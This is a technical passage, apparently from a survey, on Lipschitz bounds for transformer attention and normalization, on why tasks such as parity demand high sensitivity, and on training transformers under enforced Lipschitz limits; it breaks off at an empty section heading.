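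Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of softmax at 1/2, but this does not make attention Lipschitz. The number s multiplies the change in x_1 when the score is computed, and then, as a value, multiplies the resulting change in the weight, which gives a factor of s². According to Kim and colleagues, attention is still not Lipschitz when bias terms are added to the queries and keys.

### Distance-based attention

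Kim and colleagues also propose a replacement, called L2 attention, which scores two tokens by how close they are. The score is

−‖q_i − k_j‖² / √k,

where q_i is the query vector of token i, k_j is the key vector of token j and k is the number of entries in each. They also require the same weight matrix for queries and keys, and multiply each head's output by an additional matrix built from it. With a shared matrix, every token is at distance zero from itself, so it always gives itself the highest possible score. Distant tokens get weights that shrink exponentially with the square of their distance, which outweighs the growth in their values.

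For the inputs (0, s, −s) with all weights equal to 1, the derivative of the first output under distance-based attention is about 1.42 for s = 1 and 1.00 for s = 10 and s = 100. Its maximum over all s is about 1.65. Kim and colleagues also prove that distance-based attention can fail to be Lipschitz if the query and key matrices are allowed to differ.

Their upper bound under the ∞-norm is a product of weight-matrix norms and the factor

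4 φ⁻¹(n − 1) + 1/√k,

where φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ(z) = z·e^(z+1). The first term is about 18 for 1,000 tokens and 27 for 16,000, so it grows a little more slowly than the logarithm of n. The 2-norm bound has an additional factor of √n and would rise about sixfold over the same range. To check the growth rate, they searched for inputs with a large Jacobian in a small version of the layer, with single-number tokens and between 100 and 1,000 of them. The largest values found grew at about the same rate as the ∞-norm bound, although they stayed below it.

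Kim and colleagues then divided the distance-based attention layer by its ∞-norm bound, so that the layer's own Lipschitz constant was at most 1. They trained character-level language models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured the average negative log-likelihood on test text, where lower is better. With two layers, standard attention reached 1.061, distance-based attention 1.168 and the divided version 1.246. The gap narrowed with depth. The best results were 1.017 for standard attention with 8 layers, 1.008 for distance-based attention with 12, and 1.029 for the divided version with 16. At a fixed learning rate, standard attention did not train beyond 10 layers, while the other two trained with 18.

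The paper calls the divided version "contractive" because its attention branch contracts, but this does not make the network's steps contract. The transformer block adds the branch's output to its input, so the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2, and twelve such sums in a row can have one of up to 4,096. Kim and colleagues wanted a contractive branch to make the sum invertible, not to shrink differences between two runs.

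### What bounded inputs restore

Attention is a smooth function, so its slope is bounded on any closed, bounded set of inputs. In the example above, if s cannot exceed 10, the derivative at x_1 = 0 cannot exceed 67. Kim and colleagues mention restricting the inputs in this way but point to two difficulties. The Lipschitz constant depends on the size of the set and may be very large, and each layer has its own set because its inputs come from the layer before.

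Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, work out how large the constant can be. They consider n tokens whose vectors have length at most r. Let M be the matrix that turns two tokens into a score, so that the score of tokens x_i and x_j is x_iᵀMᵀx_j, and let S = ‖M‖r². No score can then be larger than S or smaller than −S. For a single attention head with value matrix V, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

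√3 ‖V‖ √(S²(4n + 1) + n).

For a fixed S, this grows like √n. The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at all positions.

The growth with n is real. Suppose one token sits at one point, the other n − 1 tokens sit together at another, and all of these n − 1 tokens attend almost entirely to the single one. If the single token moves by a distance d, then n − 1 outputs each move by about d or more, and the Euclidean length of the whole change is at least about √(n − 1)·d. Castin and colleagues turn this arrangement into a lower bound for the case where V is the identity matrix:

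√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2μr²)).

The number μ depends on the eigenvalues of M and is at most ‖M‖. When n is at most 1 + e^(2μr²), the lower bound is at least √(n − 1)/2. Castin and colleagues found μr² to be roughly 100 to 1,000 in the language models BERT and GPT-2. Even at 100, the condition on n holds for sequences of up to 10⁸⁶ tokens, so every practical sequence meets it.

The upper bound therefore grows with n at the right rate, but it can still be far too high. For S = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 1,001 tokens, the upper bound is about 11,000 and the lower bound about 32. Part of this gap is avoidable because the theorem uses 4n + 1 where its proof gives n + 1. Using n + 1 roughly halves the upper bound.

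Text-generating models use masked attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The same proof works for masked attention, and the theorem for this case does have n + 1. Castin and colleagues say they are the first to study the Lipschitz constant of masked attention. The Lipschitz constant of a layer with several heads is at most the sum of the heads' constants, each multiplied by the norm of the matrix that maps that head's result into the layer's output.

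### Very long sequences and very long vectors

The √n bound goes to infinity with n, but the true constant does not if S stays fixed. When scores can only lie between −S and S, no token's weight can exceed e^(2S)/n. A single token among very many cannot hold everyone's attention, which rules out the arrangement behind the √n growth. Castin and colleagues use a result based on earlier work to give an upper bound that does not depend on n:

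‖V‖(1 + 3S)e^(2S).

For S = 1 and ‖V‖ = 1, this bound is about 29.6, which is lower than the √n bound from 59 tokens onwards. For S = 100, it is about 10⁸⁹, which is too large to be useful, even though it does not depend on n. A better proof cannot remove the exponential growth, because Castin and colleagues construct cases in which the true constant also grows exponentially with r². These cases again use one token against all the others, and the number of tokens also grows exponentially.

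They also keep n fixed and lengthen all the vectors by the same factor. For almost every arrangement of tokens, each token's attention then concentrates on a single other token, and the local Lipschitz constant approaches at most ‖V‖√n, a bound that does not depend on r. The exceptions are arrangements where two tokens tie for the top score. The inputs (0, s, −s) are one such arrangement, because the first token gives every token a score of zero.

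A Lipschitz constant on a bounded set has to cover every arrangement in the set, including those close to a tie, even though an arrangement picked at random has zero probability of being an exact tie. In the example with s = 100, the slope is in the thousands when the first number is close enough to 0, not only when it is exactly 0. Castin and colleagues add that real attention is less concentrated than this, since tokens usually attend to several others.

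### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants on two kinds of input. The first was real text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten passages, ran a model on each and recorded the vectors just before a chosen attention layer. They then estimated the operator norm of the layer's Jacobian by power iteration, which finds the largest stretching factor without writing out the whole matrix. Each token has 768 entries in these models, so the matrix for 100 tokens would have 76,800 rows.

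On real text, the local constant of BERT and of a randomly initialized GPT-2 grew roughly like the fourth root of n, slower than √n. The constant of the pretrained GPT-2 could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which keeps r fixed. In the pretrained GPT-2, the length of the token vectors changes with the length of the passage because of how the model encodes positions, so S and n vary together.

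The second kind of input had one token separate from a cluster of all the others, as in the lower bound. The local Lipschitz constant then grew like √n. In the two versions of BERT tested, this happened with vectors about as long as those from real text. In the random GPT-2, it required vectors of length 100, while those from real text had a length of about 27.7.

Castin and colleagues fed these artificial vectors directly into the attention layer, so it is unclear whether any text would produce them. The real-text measurements cover only one attention layer at a time, passages of at most 100 tokens and very small changes to the vectors. Replacing a word in a question usually changes its embedding by a large amount, and the local constant at the original text does not bound the effect of such a change.

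### A chain that lengthens its own context

A chain of thought adds to the text that the model reads. If reasoning extends the context from 1,000 tokens to 16,000, n grows by a factor of 16 and the √n bound by a factor of 4. If the fourth-root growth continued far beyond the 100 tokens that Castin and colleagues tested, the typical local constant would double.

These factors are for one attention layer. The composition rule multiplies the layers' bounds, so in a model with 12 layers the combined bound could grow by a factor of up to 4¹², or about 17 million. The K-step formula, however, has a single γ for all steps, so one would have to use the value for the longest context at every step or give each step its own constant.

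But whether the bound grows with the context depends on the norm. An inequality inside the proof by Castin and colleagues limits each output position separately. If no input token moves by more than d, then, for small d, no output position moves by more than

‖V‖(1 + 2S)·d.

If one measures the distance between two states by the token that differs most, instead of summing over all tokens, the Lipschitz constant of an attention head is at most ‖V‖(1 + 2S) at any context length. This bound holds throughout the set of allowed inputs, so it covers large changes within that set as well as small ones. The example with one token against n − 1 others is consistent with this bound because every output moves by about the same amount, and only the sum over positions grows.

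The final answer depends most on the state at the last position, so the largest difference at any one position is a reasonable measure. By this measure, a longer context need not raise the bound, but the bound still depends on the size of the scores. With S = 100 and ‖V‖ = 1, the bound is 201, far below 11,000 but still far above 1.

### How normalization limits and creates sensitivity

Bounded inputs are a realistic assumption because transformers normalize their vectors. LayerNorm, the most common method, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, does not subtract the mean. It rescales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. Both outputs lie on an ellipsoid determined by the learned parameters, so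 their length cannot exceed a fixed r, however long the original vector was.

Most current transformers normalize a block's input and add the block's output to the original, unnormalized vector. The normalization limits the length of the vectors that attention receives, as Castin and colleagues' bounds require. For RMSNorm, one can absorb the learned scale factors into the attention matrices and apply the bounds with r = 1.

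Normalization has its own Lipschitz constant, which can be large. For example, on vectors with two entries, RMSNorm without its learned weights turns (10, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 10) into (0, 1.41), which reduces the distance between them from 14.1 to 2. It turns (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) into the same two outputs, but these vectors started only 0.0014 apart, so their distance grows by a factor of about 1,400.

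LayerNorm also has a steep slope when all entries of a vector are nearly equal, because their standard deviation is then close to zero. To keep the slope from growing without limit, software adds a small number to the variance before taking the square root. With the common value of 0.00001, the steepest slope is 1/√0.00001, or about 316, before the learned weights are applied. Kim and colleagues prove that LayerNorm is Lipschitz, but a Lipschitz constant in the hundreds does little to support an assumption that γ is below 1.

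Wang and colleagues expect normalization to make reasoning generally more robust because it keeps hidden states short, though they note an exception when the variance is near zero. They offer this as an intuition and leave the proof to future work. The effect depends on where the states lie. For a vector with 4,096 entries and length 140, RMSNorm multiplies small differences by at most 64/140, or about 0.46, before the learned weights are applied. States of this length are far from the steep region near zero. A Lipschitz constant for such states alone could be much lower than the global one, but using it requires showing that the reasoning never leaves them.

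### Constants for linear self-attention

Wang and colleagues derive explicit values of γ and C for a simplified model, linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. They take its trained parameters from earlier work. In that result, the parameters depend on the matrix

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (1/N)·Tr(Λ)·I,

where Λ is the covariance matrix of the training data, N is the number of training examples and Tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ. They also multiply the layer's input by a factor η between 0 and 1 before adding the attention output to it.

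With these parameters, the layer turns the pair (h, x) into the pair

(ηh, ηx + (hᵀΓ⁻¹h)x).

The first part is a reduced copy of the state. The second is a reduced copy of the question plus a multiple of it that depends on the square of the state. If ‖x‖ is at most R_x and ‖h‖ is at most R_h, the two Lipschitz constants follow from the derivatives.

Changing x affects only the second part, by a factor of η + hᵀΓ⁻¹h, so

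C ≤ η + ‖Γ⁻¹‖R_h².

Changing h by a small vector v changes the first part by ηv and the second by 2(hᵀΓ⁻¹v)x. The two parts are separate blocks of the output, so their squared lengths add up, and

γ ≤ √(η² + 4R_x²‖Γ⁻¹‖²R_h²).

This is Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues, in the form boxed in their proof. A second form in the proof multiplies ‖Γ⁻¹‖ by Tr(Γ⁻²)^(−1/4), and the statement of the lemma multiplies it by the inverse of this factor. The calculation above supports the boxed form, because one of the layer's two parameter matrices contains Tr(Γ⁻²)^(1/4) and the other contains its inverse, so they cancel. For vectors with 4,096 entries and Γ equal to the identity matrix, the extra factor is 1/8 in the proof's second form and 8 in the statement of the lemma.

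Both constants hold only while the state stays within R_h, and the lemma does not guarantee that it does. Suppose h and x are single numbers, η = 0.5 and Γ⁻¹ = 0.1, and the second part of the output becomes the next state. For x = 1, the chain goes 0.5, 0.525, 0.528 and settles. With R_x = R_h = 1, the lemma gives γ ≤ 0.54 and C ≤ 0.6. For x = 3, the chain goes 1.5, 2.2, 2.9, 4.1, 6.4, 13.9 and grows without limit, so no R_h covers the whole chain. Even R_x = R_h = 3 gives only γ ≤ 1.87. Wang and colleagues justify the limits on x and h by observing that vectors in mainstream models stay within a certain range, which is plausible for models with normalization, but their simplified layer has no normalization.

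### The tolerated perturbation in the simplified model

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues combines these constants with their K-step bound to give the largest perturbation that the model tolerates. Let R be the largest acceptable output change and β = ‖Γ⁻¹‖R_h², leaving out the trace factor. The theorem guarantees an acceptable output if

‖δ‖ ≤ (1 − γ)R / (η + β + A(1 − γ)(1 + β)γ^K),

where A‖δ‖ is an upper limit on the difference between the two starting states. For very long chains, this becomes (1 − γ)R/(η + β).

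The limit for long chains follows from the earlier bound, but the term with γ^K does not. Both runs start from zero, so substituting C = η + β gives a tolerated perturbation of (1 − γ)R/((η + β)(1 − γ^K)). With the values above for x = 1 and with R = 1, this falls from 1.67 after one step towards about 0.77 as K grows. The theorem's formula gives a smaller perturbation for every K, so it is still a valid guarantee, but if A is positive it rises with K instead of falling.

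Wang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that robustness decreases as the norms of the question and the hidden state grow. The guaranteed perturbation in the formula does shrink when R_x or R_h increases, because the attention term multiplies the two. But a smaller guarantee does not imply a larger actual change, just as a higher upper bound does not.

The norms that Wang and colleagues report for real language models show how demanding the condition γ < 1 would be. Their input norms reached 60 to 70, and most hidden-state norms were between 140 and 150. Taking R_x = 60 and R_h = 140, the boxed form gives

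γ ≤ √(η² + (16,800 × ‖Γ⁻¹‖)²).

For this to be below 1, ‖Γ⁻¹‖ has to be below 1/16,800, or about 0.00006, even if η is close to zero. If η = 0.9, ‖Γ⁻¹‖ has to be below about 0.000026. These bounds are only an illustration, because Γ belongs to the simplified model and the four language models in the experiments have no such matrix.

Within the simplified model, Γ cannot satisfy the condition if the training inputs also have norms of at most 60. The norm ‖Γ⁻¹‖ is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Γ, so this eigenvalue would have to exceed 16,800. But the eigenvalues of Λ add up to at most 60² = 3,600, so by the definition of Γ, its smallest eigenvalue is at most 10,800, whatever the number of training examples or the number of entries in the vectors. With 4,096 entries and many examples, it is at most about 0.9, which makes the lemma's upper limit on γ at least about 19,000. Lemma 1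 therefore cannot justify the assumption that γ is below 1 for vectors of this size, and Wang and colleagues rely on fitted values instead.

### The version with softmax

Wang and colleagues extend the result to softmax attention in an appendix. Lemma 2 has the same form as Lemma 1, but replaces ‖Γ⁻¹‖ with the product of the norms of the query, key, value and output matrices and the Lipschitz constant of softmax. Theorem 3 repeats Theorem 2 with the new constants. Wang and colleagues take the similarity of the two theorems as evidence that their conclusions also hold for non-linear attention.

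The upper bound on C in Lemma 2 is too low. The bound is η plus a term proportional to R_h², which leaves C ≤ η when h is zero. But attention copies information from the question through its values even when the state is zero. Suppose h and x are two tokens, each a single number, and all the weights are 1. At h = 0 and x = 0, the scores are zero and each token gets half of the attention. A small change in x therefore changes the attention output at its own position by half as much, and the total slope there is η + 0.5.

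The short proof derives the bounds by combining the Lipschitz constants of the parts, but it omits the direct route from x through the value matrix. Theorem 3 inherits the error, so it can overstate how large a perturbation the layer tolerates. Castin and colleagues' inequality includes both routes. In ‖V‖(1 + 2S), the 1 accounts for changes in the values and the 2S for changes in the attention weights.

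### From a finite constant to a contraction

For a language model that reads text, a Lipschitz constant is informative only when it is small. Requiring the constant to be finite is almost no restriction, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length allow only finitely many inputs. Any deterministic function on finitely many points has a finite Lipschitz constant, namely the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct points. Even a table that assigns a random vector to every possible question has one.

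If a layer multiplies its input by η and adds the output of one attention head, the inequality for a single head implies that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most η + ‖V‖(1 + 2S), measured at the position that changes most. This bound proves a contraction only if it is below 1, which requires ‖V‖ to be below 0.0025 when S = 100 and η = 0.5. An ordinary transformer adds the full input, so η = 1 and the bound cannot be below 1. Normalization before the head and the feedforward network after it would add their own factors.

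Lemma 1 has the same limitation. With η = 1, its bound on γ is at least 1 for any vector norms. Wang and colleagues can get a contraction only by choosing a smaller η, a factor they introduce to prevent exploding gradients. The step map of a standard transformer does not contain this factor, though a redesigned transformer can include it.

None of these results proves that a standard transformer expands differences at every step. A block that subtracts part of its input can still contract them. Proving that a trained model does so would require showing that the attention and feedforward outputs oppose differences in the state in every direction, for all states that the reasoning can reach. The bounds on attention limit only the size of its response to a change, but whether the response cancels the change or adds to it depends on the response's direction.

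## Why some reasoning tasks require high sensitivity

Suppose two questions are a distance d apart and their correct answers are a distance R apart. A function that answers both correctly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least R/d, because its output changes by R when its input changes by d.

For example, the problem 7 × 26 can be represented as the vector of its digits, (7, 2, 6). Changing the 2 to a 3 moves this vector by a distance of 1 and changes the answer from 182 to 252, so every correct solver has a Lipschitz constant of at least 70. In 7 × 26,000, the same change moves the answer by 70,000.

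These figures depend on the units. A model could store the answer divided by 1,000 in its state, but the readout would then have to multiply it by 1,000. The limit therefore applies to the chain and its readout together. If the readout has Lipschitz constant ρ, the bound on output change after K steps gives

ρ · C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) ≥ R/d.

With γ = 0.8 and C = 1, the factor multiplying ρ is at most 5, so ρ must be at least 14 when R/d = 70. A proof that their product is below 70 would also prove that the model gets at least one of 7 × 26 and 7 × 36 wrong.

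### Parity as a chain of steps

The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A chain can solve it with a single number as its state, +1 if the count of ones so far is even and −1 if it is odd. Each step reads one bit and flips the sign of the state if the bit is a one.

Suppose two strings differ only in their first bit. After the first step, one state is +1 and the other is −1. Every later step either flips the sign of both or leaves both unchanged, so the states stay 2 apart until the end. The step is therefore not a contraction, so its state constant γ is at least 1.

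If γ were 0.9, the two states would be at most 2 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.01, apart after 50 more steps. A readout would need a Lipschitz constant of about 194 to move them 2 apart again. A readout that uses only the sign could still work, because a state of ±0.9^k has the right sign at every step k. But contraction would make the chain easier to disrupt, because after 50 steps a disturbance of just over 0.005 could reverse the answer.

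The same argument applies to any step that rearranges a fixed, finite set of states without merging any of them, such as keeping track of a remainder after division by 7. Such a step can't be a contraction, because a contraction would send the two closest states to two different states that are even closer together, and the set has no such pair.

### Rereading the question

A contracting step can still solve parity if it takes the whole string x as input each time. Let P(x) be +1 or −1 according to the parity of x. The step map f(h, x) = 0.9h + 0.1P(x) has γ = 0.9 and, starting from h = 0, reaches 0.995 × P(x) after 50 steps. But every step already computes P(x), so repeating the step adds nothing to the computation.

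A step that tracks only the bits read so far has a similar problem. With γ = 0.9, the state accounts for at most 1.8 of the required difference of 2, so the other 0.2 has to come from the question. This means that, for a fixed state, the step's output must change by at least 0.2 whenever any one of the earlier bits flips. By the 50th bit, a single step has to recompute something that depends on all the bits before it.

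This is demanding because one step must respond to so many different bits. The input constant C does not measure that difficulty. If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, a flip moves the question by 2, and C = 0.1 is enough. Average sensitivity measures the difficulty by counting the bits whose flip changes the answer and averaging that count over all strings. For three bits, it is 1 for the function that returns the first bit, 1.5 for majority vote and 3 for parity. For n bits, it stays at 1 for the first-bit function, grows like √n for majority and equals n for parity.

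### How far one token can move a transformer

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer's response to a single token shrinks as the input grows. Replacing any token except the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The result assumes softmax attention, a fixed number of layers, fixed weights and bounded vectors.

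Like the bound for very long sequences, the proof starts from the fact that scores between −A and A keep every attention weight below e^(2A)/n. The vector at the replaced position may change by a fixed amount, but this change reaches the other positions only through attention, so their vectors change by an amount of order 1/n. In the next layer, each position averages many changes of order 1/n and one larger change with a weight of order 1/n, so the total is again of order 1/n. The same argument applies through any fixed number of layers.

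For A = 1 and 1,001 tokens, no weight can exceed 0.0074. For A = 10, the same formula gives a limit above 1 until the input has about 485 million tokens, so it doesn't restrict the weights at ordinary lengths. Hahn also notes that the result is asymptotic and that for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that solves parity up to that length.

Odd and even strings, however, become harder for a fixed transformer to tell apart as the strings get longer. Hahn considers random strings that can end only after an even number of ones and has the model predict the next symbol. If the readout is Lipschitz, the model's loss approaches that of guessing from overall symbol frequencies. A recurrent network, which updates one state as it reads each token, can avoid this problem by storing the parity in that state, as the chain with γ = 1 does.

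Later constructions get around the limit by dropping one of its assumptions. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy, and used layer normalization to bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Normalization can magnify a difference of order 1/n back to full size.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, because its average sensitivity grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Two layers can compute it under some impractical assumptions. Their own four-layer construction uses softmax and no layer normalization. It directs attention to the position whose number equals the count of ones, then reads off whether that position is even. To single out one position among n, it uses position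 vectors that grow with the position number, so the scores have no fixed limit A and Hahn's result does not apply.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Transformers trained on parity usually fail on long strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this to average sensitivity. Existence proofs do not explain the failure, and the paper argues that the 1/n limit does not either, because that limit would also make it hard to report the first bit of a string, which transformers learn easily.

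The first result is that a transformer with high average sensitivity needs either large weights or strong magnification by layer normalization, and for parity this requirement grows with length. The second is that if a transformer computes parity, even tiny random changes to its weights alter its output on sufficiently long strings by an average squared amount of about 1 or more. That is as bad as always answering 0 when the correct answers are +1 and −1. The correct weights therefore sit at a sharp minimum of the loss, a narrow low point that training is unlikely to find and can easily leave.

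Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean, and barely rose with length. In 25-bit runs, the loss on parity dropped suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same time.

Written intermediate steps remove most of this difficulty by reducing the number of inputs that each step must combine. If a model writes the parity of each prefix, the next value depends only on the previous value and one new bit, so each step has an average sensitivity of 2, however long the string is. In the experiment with written steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. However, flipping one written value still flips the next, so γ remains at least 1 and the chain does not contract.

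Hahn and Rofin's theorems have limits. They concern very long inputs and transformers without the causal mask of text generators, and they describe the loss landscape, not the course of training. Later work fills some of these gaps:

- *Training.* *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to solve parity if the training data include the correct intermediate steps. Without those steps, one layer is not enough.
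- *Generalization.* Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper bound on the parity error that grows linearly with length with written steps and exponentially without them. The bound assumes an idealized learner whose solution has weights no larger and a minimum no sharper than a hand-built one. As both results are upper bounds, they do not prove that the learner without steps does worse.
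- *Chain length.* Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that a chain for parity must grow at least in proportion to the input. Their proof covers causal masking, but assumes that each attention head selects a single token.

Amiri and colleagues also tested shorter chains, on strings of up to 500 bits. Models still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third prefix parity, but not when they skipped many more. Writing a repeated filler symbol instead of the parities helped much less, even when the filler was longer than the input. In the same analysis, the average sensitivity of a product's middle digits grows in proportion to the number of digits, while every digit of a sum has low average sensitivity. A model trained on 12-digit binary multiplication without a chain was less accurate on the middle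 digits of the product.

A network can learn to carry out some chains of thought in its layers instead of writing out the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats the parity of a hidden subset of bits as a tree of two-bit parities, which has two levels when four bits are relevant. During training, padding gradually replaces the written results, so the model has to compute them in its hidden states.

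A network with a fixed number of layers cannot replace every written chain of reasoning with internal computation. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) study running products of rearrangements, where each step must keep different partial results apart, as in parity. For one set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, they conclude that no fixed number of passes does better than guessing on long inputs. For standard transformers, this conclusion depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits. Their small transformers solved every tested length from 8 to 128 with a written chain, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased it.

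### Sensitivity to wording and to content

A solver has to change its answer when 7 × 26 becomes 7 × 36, but it shouldn't when "What is 7 × 26?" becomes "Calculate 7 × 26". The first change is required sensitivity, because the correct answer is different. Changing the answer in the second case would be harmful sensitivity.

A single Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change in response to either wording or content, so it can't be used to distinguish sensitivity to one from sensitivity to the other. Suppose a question consists of two numbers, a for its wording and b for its content, and the correct answer is 7b. The function f(a, b) = 7b is always right, and the function g(a, b) = 7a responds only to wording, but both have a Lipschitz constant of 7.

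A low enough Lipschitz constant would guarantee that rewording a question barely changes the answer, but that constant may be too low for the answers to be correct. If a rewording moves the question by D, guaranteeing that the answer moves by no more than r requires a constant of at most r/D. Correctness requires a constant of at least R/d, where R is the distance between the correct answers to two questions that are d apart. Both conditions can hold only if D is at most d·r/R. For 7 × 26, take R/d = 70 and r = 0.5, half the gap between whole numbers. The guarantee then covers only rewordings that move the question by 1/140 or less, whereas changing one digit moves it by 1. Rewordings usually replace several tokens, so they are unlikely to move the question that little.

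Research on image classifiers shows that this conflict can arise in practice. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that networks were too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. The researchers could alter the content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training for stability within a fixed distance made networks even less sensitive to relevant changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that altered the content of handwritten digits without changing the model's decision. The attack could reduce the true accuracy of some models with proven robustness to that of random guessing.

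One could instead use two input constants, a small one for changes in wording and a larger one for changes in content. This requires classifying each change as wording or content, which depends on the question. Replacing "big" with "large" doesn't change the answer to most arithmetic problems, but it does change the answer to a question about how many letters the sentence has.

The state constant γ has the same weakness. Suppose a parity chain computes h_k = x_k · tanh(3h_(k−1)), where x_k is −1 for an input bit of 1 and +1 for a bit of 0. Its states settle near +0.995 and −0.995. If a disturbance moves a state from 0.995 to 0.895, the next step reduces the error from 0.1 to about 0.004. But two runs with different partial results stay about 1.99 apart, as the task requires. The step shrinks differences close to each valid state and expands them around zero, where its slope is 3. A single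 γ for all states must therefore be 3, and over 50 steps the resulting bound would allow an early disturbance to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10²³.

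## Networks built to satisfy a Lipschitz bound

Engineers can also design a network to satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound. They limit how much each part can enlarge the difference between two inputs, enforce those limits during training, and combine them into one bound for the whole network. The composition rule guarantees that this bound holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the network can still learn its task.

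### Limiting each part of a transformer

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built language models of up to 145 million parameters this way. They measure a vector by its RMS norm, its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. They measure the distance between two sequences by the largest difference at any token position, so their bound does not grow with the length of the text.

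Their first limit applies to the weight matrices. Under this norm, no matrix may have an operator norm above a chosen value σ.

The residual branches need a different treatment. An ordinary residual block, x + φ(x), can double the bound even if φ has a constant of only 1. Newhouse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average,

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·φ(x),

where N is the number of residual branches. If every φ has a constant of at most b, all N branches together have a constant of at most

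(1 + (b − 1)/N)^N.

For N = 24, the bound is 1 when b = 1 and 2.7 when b = 2. It is about 10²⁴ when b = 227, the limit for a feedforward block whose two matrices both have norm 16. Averaging therefore keeps the bound small only if the blocks have constants close to 1.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, who scored tokens by distance, Newhouse and colleagues keep dot-product attention but divide the dot product by d, the number of entries in a query, instead of the usual √d. Two vectors with 128 entries and RMS norm 1 can have a dot product of up to 128. The usual scaling turns this into a score of 11.3, and the new scaling turns it into 1. The constant of attention, as a function of its queries, keys and values, is then at most

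max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are the largest RMS norms among the values, queries and keys. This is 1 as long as none of them exceeds 1. A change in one hidden state can alter its query, key and value together, so the designers also multiply the output of attention by 1/3.

They remove layer normalization and divide the activation function GeLU by 1.1289, its maximum slope. Without normalization, nothing resets the length of the hidden states, yet the bound on attention depends on that length. They therefore first calculate the greatest length the hidden states could reach at each layer, then use those lengths to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant.

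### Keeping the weights within their limits

Earlier work had mostly controlled a transformer's Lipschitz constants at the start of training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues published LipsFormer, a vision transformer made of Lipschitz components. As Newhouse and colleagues describe it, LipsFormer subtracts the mean of each vector without dividing by the standard deviation, uses a form of attention based on cosines, and gives each residual branch a small learned weight. It does not constrain its weight matrices during training, so the bound can grow. Its published code also sets a small protective constant in the attention normalization to zero, which may leave no finite bound. With that constant set to 0.000001, a language model of this design had a bound of about 2 × 10¹²⁹ after training.

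Enforcing a limit throughout training is easier if each update to the weights has a known size. Whether it does depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, a common optimizer, does not control the operator norm of its updates. Muon, a newer one, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, which keeps the update's operator norm at or below the learning rate η.

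With Muon, even ordinary weight decay strictly limits the norm of a weight matrix. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, where λ sets its strength and η is the learning rate. The update adds at most η to the norm, so a matrix with norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the step. This bound equals w when w = 1/λ, so a norm that starts below 1/λ can never exceed it. For example, with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, decay removes 0.02 from a norm of 10, which is also the most an update can add.

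Weight decay and spectral normalization, which divides a matrix by its largest singular value, both shrink all singular values by the same proportion, including small ones that do not affect the bound. Newhouse and colleagues designed a "spectral soft cap" that mostly affects the large ones. It replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³, then replaces t with t + αt³. With α = 0.2, a singular value of 1 falls to about 0.90, while one of 0.1 changes by about a thousandth of a per cent. They prove that, for the Muon optimizer, a suitable α always keeps the matrix within its limit.

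A stricter option is to make the weight matrices orthogonal, so that every singular value equals 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A square orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, so it loses no information but cannot suppress irrelevant directions. In tests on small image classifiers trained with Muon, pushing all singular values towards 1 came within 4 per cent of the baseline accuracy. Spectral normalization and the two capping methods came within 1 per cent, with lower Lipschitz bounds than the baseline.

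Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 image classifiers and 800 small transformers to compare the methods. At a given Lipschitz bound, Muon consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. The researchers also attacked two classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, each about 45 per cent accurate on clean images. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. The two were also trained with different optimizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

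*Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) connects the same kind of norm constraint to the design of Muon and related optimizers. It points out that a Lipschitz condition sets only upper limits, so it cannot rule out "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features barely change.

### Accuracy under an enforced bound

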